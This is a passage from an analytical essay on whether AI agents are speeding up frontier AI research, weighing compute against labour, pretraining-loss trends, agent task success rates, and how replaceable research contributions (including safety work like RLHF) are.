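Even an exact figure for labour wouldn't be enough to determine ρ, which measures how well labour can replace experiments. The disputed values of ρ imply speed-ups too similar to distinguish using METR's data, even after a roughly tenfold increase in labour.

### Compute for testing the extra ideas

The extra help may have come from experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic used to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to give them more chips.

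Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and each unit of compute costs the same as the last, it is best to increase research compute by a factor of *K* too. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

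If labour and experiments both grow by a factor of *K*, research input also grows by *K*, instead of by the square root of *K* as it does when only labour grows. Much less labour would then explain the same acceleration. For multipliers to grow 2.5 times as fast, *K* would have to be about 3 after six months at β = 0.3, or about 6 at β = 1, compared with 10 and 30 for labour alone.

The weak point is the assumption that the price of compute is constant. Anthropic can't buy unlimited chips at short notice, and chips it moves to experiments are no longer available for training or for customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains that labour's share of the combined effect reaches 80% if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic might also have been too slow to move chips to experiments. But that would justify giving AI 80%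 of the credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year on average since 2023, and recent growth has been close to that, with no obvious surge. So if its experiments grew much faster than before, Anthropic probably moved chips to them from other uses. That is possible, but Tadepalli infers it from what would be rational for Anthropic, not from data on what the company did.

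Staff comments in the assessment suggest that both ideas and compute are still scarce. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. Another described people trying ten ideas to see what works, which requires code that is quick to write and enough chips to run all ten. METR, however, does not expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, perhaps because Anthropic can keep adding more.

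The assessment is evidence that Anthropic has not yet reached a compute ceiling. It is much weaker evidence that ideas alone can drive progress, because experiment compute may have grown too. Quarterly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute since early 2024 would settle most of this dispute. If growth in experiment compute didn't speed up while algorithmic progress more than doubled, extra thinking has been replacing many experiments.

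### Whether reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late

The blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation, in which AI researchers matter much less. Anthropic started using reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, so its recent acceleration may be the same gain others had already made.

The timing gives this some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AECI growth at Anthropic increased by the same proportion about eighteen months later. A late start would also explain why the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer.

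This explanation is also compatible with METR's finding on training compute. If Anthropic moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, its total training compute could keep growing at the old rate while its models improved faster. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treats a similar shift across the industry as a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

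But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI's, so an eighteen-month delay would mean it expanded the method very slowly afterwards. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for each kind of training, but credited AI with most of the current acceleration. Reinforcement learning may explain more of the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic could test this by publishing its reinforcement learning compute for each model. If that compute has stopped growing unusually fast and AECI scores keep rising at the new rate, a late start can't be the main cause.

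### What pretraining loss measures

Benchmark scores combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, while *pretraining loss* measures only the effect of pretraining. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the token that follows had probability *p*, the loss at that point is −ln *p*. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

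In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most other training methods draw on the intelligence that pre-training produces. He published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. He did so knowing it would show competitors where OpenAI stands, because he wants companies to set common safety limits based on loss and other measures.

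Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17% a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

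### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

A sevenfold break is too large to be an ordinary improvement on a healthy trend. Under a standard scaling law,

$$\text{loss} = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is here the effective compute used for pre-training, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *k* and α are constants. Loss then falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate of *C* and to the remaining avoidable loss. To fall seven times as fast, it needs the logarithm of *C* to grow at least seven times as fast.

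If *C* had been growing 12-fold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 36 million-fold (12^7) a year. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold. So either OpenAI's pre-training was barely progressing before 2026, or the scaling law doesn't fit these measurements well.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives reasons to think that pre-training had stalled. OpenAI had failed to scale it up for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all the improvements it had accumulated and also use compute that it had not been able to use well before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for one or more further increases in scale,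 since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

New discoveries could also have contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But researchers could have found most of the ideas behind a 2026 model's efficiency in 2024 or 2025 and waited for a training run that worked.

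The choice of test data could partly explain the break. OpenAI measured loss on code from a single company, and developers have worked increasingly hard on training models to write code. More code in the training data, or more code in a similar style, could lower this loss without improving models as much on other text. Thirteen models are also too few to locate the break precisely, as the range from four to ten shows.

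The next year should help distinguish between these explanations. If the improvement comes from accumulated ideas and unused compute, it should fade once OpenAI has used them up, probably during 2027. If AI researchers are causing it, it should continue or speed up.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

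Anthropic's smaller break favours gw's explanation. METR thinks AI has roughly doubled progress at Anthropic, so if AI-driven discovery had caused most of OpenAI's break, Anthropic's should be similarly clear. A smaller break makes more sense if Anthropic's pre-training never stalled.

OpenAI's break also doesn't appear in two broader measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. In an informal note on December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Both indices allow long outputs, so better use of those tokens can raise scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes. They suggested that the balance between this skill and pretraining has varied between OpenAI's models, which could hide the break in the indices.

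According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised scores on capability indices but hardly changed loss, so loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. A company that expands reinforcement learning first and repairs its pre-training later could see its benchmark scores rise quickly in one period and its loss fall quickly in the next, even if its research never sped up overall.

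The curves aren't evidence that OpenAI was short of ideas. If gw is right, the company had a two-year backlog of useful ideas that it couldn't turn into better models because large training runs weren't working. More chips alone might not have helped either. Researchers would need the pre-training compute for each of the 13 models to estimate how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods and data. They would also need dates for the main improvements to tell how many of those methods were new in 2026.

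### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. The research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) warns that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

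In November, a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed. Without help, they completed 46% of the tasks assigned in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

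Monitoring runs and writing inference code both affect how much a company can do with its chips. An agent that notices a failing run early saves the compute the run would have wasted. Better inference code lets the same chips run more agents, but agents still write inference code badly.

If agents took over 46% of a researcher's work without using any human time, and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would work 1/0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times at March's rate. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over 90% of the work.

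This probably overstates the gain on existing work, because researchers tend to hand over tasks that agents can do, and they have to check the results. But it leaves out work that nobody would have done without agents, such as running dozens of extra variants of an experiment. OpenAI's data make a tenfold speed-up across all of research harder to believe, but they don't refute Cotra's figure, which is for another company with different models.

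According to the November figures, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers.

How a company divides its research chips between agents and experiments would be good evidence of how much it values each. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, a company gets the most research from its budget by spending on labour and experiments in proportion to their weights. If OpenAI spent equal amounts on labour (staff and agents) and experiments, it would be acting as if each had a weight of one half. If the share of chips for agents keeps rising, researchers are probably finding that extra thinking is worth more than extra experiments.

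The growing number of experiments is harder to interpret. If researchers ran three times as many experiments on the same chips, each would get a third of the compute on average. The increase could mean that researchers had learned to get the same information from smaller tests, or that they were running more tests of less promising ideas. To tell which, outsiders would need to know the chip-hours per experiment and the proportion of results that led to changes in later models. So far OpenAI's record supports the claim that research labour is getting cheaper, but doesn't show whether ideas or compute now limit progress.

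### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, avoids some of these problems by fixing the hardware. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible. Since the chips and the target stay the same, every new record comes from better methods or better code. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions of humans and agents to see what it could learn from such contests about the speed of AI research.

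Muon, an improved method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, appeared in the third record, and contestants were still finding new designs for parts of the transformer more than fifty records later. Unlike humans, METR's own agents soon ran out of improvements. A full training run takes only minutes, so compute hardly limits anyone in this setting, and the main constraint is good ideas, especially for agents.

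Research at the frontier may be different, because each test costs far more and some improvements don't carry over to larger models. Muon did carry over, and Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But one success doesn't show how many of the other improvements would carry over. METR also notes that agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, so an agent that sets a record may not have discovered the ideas behind it.

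The list of records also leaves out failed attempts. If contestants published their failures, researchers could calculate how many ideas and how much compute each success took, and whether either number is rising. AI companies could then test the successful methods in far larger models. If most still worked, companies could do much of their search for new methods in runs of a few minutes, and a shortage of chips would slow them much less.

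## How replaceable a research contribution is in each scenario

How much one contribution adds to AI progress depends on how long others would have taken to make it and how much progress it brings in the meantime. A modest method that nobody else would have found for ten years can add more than a brilliant one that a rival would have found next week. Slower growth in computing power or a large increase in the number of AI researchers would change both quantities, sometimes in opposite directions.

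### Months of progress and months of waiting

Suppose a researcher finds a training method with a compute multiplier of 1.5, so that developers can get the same model from two thirds of the compute. If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, ordinary progress would deliver the same gain in

$$v = 12 \times \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln G} \text{ months}$$

When effective compute grows 12-fold, *v* is 2.0 months. If growth in compute slows while algorithms keep improving as before, effective compute grows 4.5-fold and *v* is 3.2 months. If algorithms slow down too, growth falls to 2.1-fold (2.07 before rounding) and *v* rises to 6.7 months. The same method is worth more months in a slowdown because the field takes longer to gain as much in other ways.

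Let *T* be the number of months others would have needed to find the method. For those *T* months, AI is *v* months further along than it would have been, and then the lead disappears because others would have found the method by then. So a milestone arrives early by at most *v* or *T* months, whichever is less, and milestones much further away than *T* arrive no earlier. Multiplying *v* by *T* gives a rough total for comparing scenarios. If *v* is 2.0 and *T* is 12, AI is two months ahead for a year, and the total is 24.

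This simple version leaves out two things. First, the new method should be compared with the next-best one, not with having none. If developers could have used an existing alternative with a multiplier of 1.4, the new method improves on it by only 7%, which is worth about ten days at 12-fold growth.

Second, some of the effect lasts, because the people who would have made the discovery can work on something else. In a field of 1,000 equally good researchers, each supplies a thousandth of the research labour, even if others would soon have had all of that person's ideas. A researcher can therefore matter more than the replaceability of each idea suggests.

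### How often others find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and don't depend on any single inventor. Critics called the list imprecise about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected more than 260 cases in 1961 and went further, regarding independent discovery by several people as the rule. Brooke explains that when a discovery had only one author, Merton thought this was usually because the first success had forestalled the others.

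Such lists show that independent discovery happens but not how often, because they leave out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that cover whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The figure is similar in structural biology, where researchers submit nearly every protein structure to a shared database before publication, so the database also records the teams that came second. About 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

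If a project takes a year, and the chance that someone else publishes its result stays at 2–3% a year after its author gives up, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years. On these figures, most research is very hard to replace. But most research also has little effect, and important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%.

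Major inventions have had even more competition. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, several people had described a workable version or made a serious attempt, and for 72, several had succeeded or come close. The second number is the better guide to replaceability, because the first includes cases like a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley goes further, claiming that almost every significant technology is invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from accidents or experimental errors.

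We can learn little about *T* itself from these counts. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the same decade. But an inventor who was five years behind would probably have stopped after hearing of the first success, so historians can't observe how long that person would have taken.

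Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to study breakthroughs on a larger scale. They looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and treated these as discoveries of the same thing. Breakthroughs often came in groups, and a few groups were very large. However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index behind the method measures changes in citation patterns, which needn't reflect scientific breakthroughs. Li, Lin and Wu's study therefore adds only modest support to the older lists.

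Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery is close to inevitable only if enough capable people are working on the problem, and nobody knows how many is enough. If a funder pays only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may not happen for a long time. An AI company that is short of chips has the same reason to avoid duplication, and by doing so could unintentionally make its researchers harder to replace.

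Separation between groups of researchers has a similar effect. Scientists on the two sides of the First World War lost most of their contact, and Clancy describes a study showing that the topics of their papers became less similar each year. After the Cold War, an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Secrecy between AI companies could also make their research diverge, but they can test each other's products and learn from them which research to pursue.

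### The months after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and about five months before Anthropic released its first reasoning model. Taken at face value, these gaps put *T* at four or five months.

The 130 days measure how long a company took to catch up with a known success, not how long it would have taken alone. The true figure could be longer, because OpenAI had the method before the release and DeepSeek might have given up sooner without knowing that it worked. It could also be shorter, because a rival may have had a working version months before releasing it.

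Even so, the case shows how a short *T* limits the effect of a big discovery. If reasoning methods had a compute multiplier of 10, they would be worth 11 months of progress at 12-fold growth. But if others would have developed them 130 days later, discovering them first could not have brought any milestone forward by more than 130 days.

### What more researchers do to the wait

If others would need 12 months to find a method today, ten times as much research labour would cut the wait to 1.2 months, provided that discovery speeds up in proportion to labour. Cotra thinks AI has already added roughly that much labour at Anthropic. If the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments, the wait is 3.8 months. If it rises only with the fourth root (a weight of 0.25 on labour), the wait is 6.7 months. How replaceable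 researchers become therefore depends on the same disputed question of how much progress relies on experiments rather than thinking.

All of these figures assume that the extra researchers work in the area where the idea would be found. An idea that others have a 2.5% chance of finding each year, like the typical academic project, has a median wait of 27 years. Ten times the effort in that area would cut the wait to 2.7 years, but ten times the effort in the field as a whole might leave it at 27 if all the new researchers worked on popular topics instead.

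There is some evidence of crowding. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed the main keywords of 7.2 million computer science papers. They measured how unequally attention was spread across the keywords, on a scale from 0, where every keyword gets the same attention, to near 1, where a few get nearly all of it. The measure stayed at 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Of 918,862 moves that researchers made between subfields, 54% were into AI.

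The measure is crude, and so is their method of counting every noun that appears regularly in abstracts as one idea. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds a decline in the variety of topics in computer science, but an almost steady one that began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Both studies cover published papers, but much of the research that matters for the largest models stays inside companies.

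AI tools might narrow research further. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others. The range of topics shrank by 4.6%, because work that used AI moved towards areas with plenty of data. That decline is small, but people were still choosing the topics. If automated researchers chose them, copies of one model might pick much more similar topics.

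Work in unfashionable directions is therefore the most likely to remain hard to replace. Clancy draws a similar conclusion about ideas whose importance isn't obvious beforehand. Few people search for them, so if one person gives up, the next may come along much later. Potter offers weak evidence against this. His list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only afterwards, and the overall rate of multiple invention was still high. But he didn't calculate a separate rate for those inventions, which would test the claim more directly.

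### The value of an extra idea when tests are scarce

When researchers have more ideas than they can test, an extra idea helps only if it displaces a worse one. Suppose a company has *n* ideas, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enough chips to test and use one. If it can tell which idea is best, its expected value is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 0.909 with ten ideas and 0.917 with eleven, so the eleventh adds 0.0076. The hundred-and-first adds only 0.0001.

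Coming up with the best idea isn't worth much more. Without the best of ten ideas, the company would have tested the second best, and the expected value would have fallen by 0.09, from 0.91 to 0.82. If the company couldn't run a test, it would lose the whole 0.91, which is ten times as much.

The example also assumes that the company can rank its ideas perfectly before testing them. If it had to pick at random, the expected value would be 0.5 whether it had ten ideas or a million, so extra ideas would add nothing. With ten ideas, choosing perfectly instead of at random adds 0.41, more than 50 times as much as the eleventh idea. If the company chose at random, a second test would add 0.17, because it could keep the better of two results. Research taste and chips therefore become more valuable relative to new ideas as the number of ideas grows.

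But this result depends heavily on the assumption that no idea can be worth more than 1. Research may have a few ideas that are worth far more than the rest. Suppose instead that every idea is worth at least 1, and that only a quarter as many ideas exceed any given value as exceed half that value. (This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.) The expected best of *n* ideas then keeps growing, roughly with the square root of *n*:

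| | Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Rare, very large values |
|---|---|---|
| Average idea | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected best of 10 | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| Added by the 11th idea | 0.0076 | 0.27 |
| Added by the 101st idea | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 101st idea, as a share of an average idea | 0.02% | 4% |

If the values of ideas are spread evenly, the 101st idea adds about one-eightieth as much as the 11th, but if a few rare ideas are worth far more than the rest, it still adds a third as much. Nobody has measured which pattern fits AI research. Sutskever's examples, such as the transformer, suggest a few enormous successes, while most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute.

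Even in the second case, the company has to recognise the very large idea among a hundred others before testing any of them. For example, the value of multi-query attention wasn't obvious from small tests. If large ideas usually look ordinary at first, having many ideas would help less than the right-hand column suggests, and the ability to spot the exceptional one would be very valuable.

Merton pointed out that a discovery can also have no effect because nobody notices it. A second independent discovery makes it more likely that other researchers will hear of the idea and use it. With thousands of AI-written proposals to choose from, the person who gets a company to test a neglected idea might deserve more credit than the one who first wrote it down.

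### The three scenarios side by side

The table applies the two quantities to a method with a compute multiplier of 1.5. The waits are assumptions chosen to illustrate each scenario, not forecasts:

| Scenario | Worth in months of progress (*v*) | Months until others find it (*T*) | *v* × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any slowdown | 2.0 | 12 | 24 |
| Ideas decide, same number of searchers | 3.2 | 12 | 38 |
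| Ideas decide, three times as many searchers | 3.2 | 4 to 7 | 13 to 22 |
| Algorithms slow along with compute | 6.7 | 12 to 41 | 80 to 275 |
| Ideas become abundant | 1.8 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 2 to 7 |

**If ideas decide progress,** each improvement is worth about 65% more time than before the slowdown. Companies would respond by putting more people on the search. If the rate of discovery rises in proportion to the number of researchers, 65% more researchers would cancel the gain for any one contributor. If it rises with the square root, it would take 2.7 times as many researchers. Those working where the newcomers don't go would therefore gain most. A researcher who finds the next obvious improvement to reinforcement learning would probably be easier to replace than today, while one who pursues an unpopular theory of how models generalise would not.

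**If algorithms slow along with compute,** the totals look large, but most of the value is due to the chips. The upper figure of 41 months comes from assuming that the wait for each discovery lengthens by the same factor as algorithmic progress slows, about 3.4. An author with a good idea and no chips would wait as long as everyone else. In the example with ten ideas, the author of the best one was responsible for a tenth of the value of the test. A tenth of 80 is 8, which is well below the total before the slowdown.

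Control of compute is therefore the hardest contribution to replace in this scenario. Whoever decides which experiments run can reject one and delay a discovery by years, or approve another and bring a discovery forward. Ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments would also be very valuable, because every later experiment would benefit from them. If companies respond to the shortage by allowing only one team to work on each problem, that team also becomes harder to replace, for the reason Merton gave.

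**If ideas become abundant** (the last row), the assumption is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year and compute 1.5-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Each improvement is worth slightly less than before the slowdown, and others find it within weeks or a few months, so the total value of a contribution falls by 70% to 90%. Rare, very large ideas could be an exception, but only if the automated researchers keep missing them.

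Choosing well among ideas should remain valuable in this scenario, although AI may take over the choosing. The best models already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts on TasteVal's small problems, but TasteVal didn't test how well they choose which problem to work on. So people who pick good experiments on familiar problems could become replaceable soon. There is much less evidence about whether AI could replace those who choose what the whole company should work on.

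Work on evaluation could stay valuable for longer. A company with a million candidate improvements needs to tell reliably which ones work, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. A good test also helps the company choose among all later ideas. But companies would badly want better tests in this scenario, and many automated researchers would presumably work on them.

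AI systems could try thousands of ways to filter public text, which would make any one filter easy to replace. But they can't reproduce one company's exclusive records, or laboratory measurements that take months, by reasoning alone. In a compute slowdown, exclusive data would become more valuable, like a new method, because rivals would need longer to catch up through larger training runs.

### Safety research that may also raise capabilities

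Some research makes AI both safer and more capable, and the people doing it have to decide whether the gain in capability outweighs the gain in safety. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he thought simple alignment methods had to work before researchers could study harder problems. In 2023 he defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

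His reply to the charge of speeding up AI relied on both parts of replaceability, value and timing. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more important, somebody was more certain to develop it. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. His wild guess was that his work had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

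A critic in the comments disputed both parts. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. No other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment.

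Christiano answered that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was much more capable than GPT-3, and that the free chat interface mattered more than the training method. He thought people had underestimated language models and expected them to realise this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The critic put total AI investment at 200 to 500 billion dollars, and Christiano was willing to accept that an extra 10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because the money would go more directly towards advanced AI and because Microsoft and Google had started to race.

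Part of this disagreement is about how good the next-best method was. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* notes that one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, trained with RLHF, performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters. The larger model was the original GPT-3, which had no training of this kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF added to imitation. Christiano, who had seen direct comparisons of the two methods, described the difference as real but modest. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly lacked RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly. Nobody ran the clean experiment of training the same model both ways and releasing both.

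Another commenter made a more general argument that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety benefits of doing it early should disappear along with the harm. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to make things happen sooner.

The commenter is right that replaceability reduces both the good and the harm a project does. If each is a fixed amount for every month that the project comes early, a shorter *T* shrinks both by the same proportion and can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Replaceability can change whether the project does more good than harm only if others would have taken longer to produce one part of it than the other. Suppose a project produces a capability gain that does two units of harm a month and a safety insight that does one unit of good a month. If companies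 would have found the capability gain after 12 months, and nobody else would have had the safety insight for 36, the project does 24 units of harm and 36 of good. If others would have taken equally long to find both, it would do twice as much harm as good.

Others would plausibly take longer to make a given safety discovery than a capability discovery, because companies have a strong commercial reason to look for capability gains and a weaker one to study how their models fail. But the same reasoning counts against a safety project in an unfashionable area if it discovers a much better way to train models. Others might have taken years to find that method, so the harm from the discovery would last for years too.

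When compute growth slows, any capability gain from safety research brings AI forward by more months, so safety researchers would have more reason to think before publishing a method that saves compute. When ideas are abundant, publishing an ordinary training improvement does little harm, since automated researchers would find it within weeks. A safety contribution would also be easy to replace if companies gave automated researchers all the chips they needed for safety work. If companies gave nearly all the chips to capabilities, safety results would stay scarce while capability results became plentiful, so work that produced both would look better than it does now.

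Evaluations are a harder case. A new test of whether a model can do dangerous research helps outsiders judge the risk, but developers could also use it to pick training methods that make models better at research. When testing is the bottleneck, a reliable test might speed up progress more than another idea would. The researchers who write it could reduce this side effect by keeping the questions private and reporting only the scores needed for safety decisions.

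### Responsibility and the cost of an earlier date

"Someone else would have done it" is a claim about how much difference an action made, and it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. A getaway driver is still responsible for taking part in a robbery even if the gang had a second driver waiting.

The excuse that someone else would have found an improvement anyway is weakest when many people can make it at once. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year through improvements that each multiply it by 1.5, so that fewer than three of them account for a year's progress. If ten companies could each have found all of them, every company can truthfully say that the year would have gone much the same without it. But together the companies caused all of that progress, which would not have happened if all ten had held back.

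A replaceable contribution can also do harm by speeding up progress. If a method would otherwise have appeared 1.2 months later, a dangerous ability could arrive up to 1.2 months sooner, and people preparing for it would lose that time. The loss from one project may be a few days, as Christiano guessed for his own work. If fifty projects each brought the same danger forward by a week and the effects added up, the total would be almost a year.

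Christiano had a partial answer to this. He thought that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so losing time early does less harm than losing it later. He also argued that holding back a method makes people underestimate what AI can do, so change comes faster and more abruptly when they find out. A commenter objected that it would be better for everyone to agree not to rush at that point. Who is right depends on whether companies and governments would use the extra time, a question that has become more practical since Anthropic's chief executive and others began proposing ways to pace AI development.

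Estimates of *T* are also easy to bias. The evidence supports values from about four months for reasoning models to decades for an ordinary academic paper, and a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to prefer the shorter figure. What others will do can also change. If a company speeds up because it expects its rivals to, the rivals have more reason to speed up too. If companies agreed to slow down and outsiders could check that they had, a company that broke the agreement could no longer assume that someone else would have done the same.
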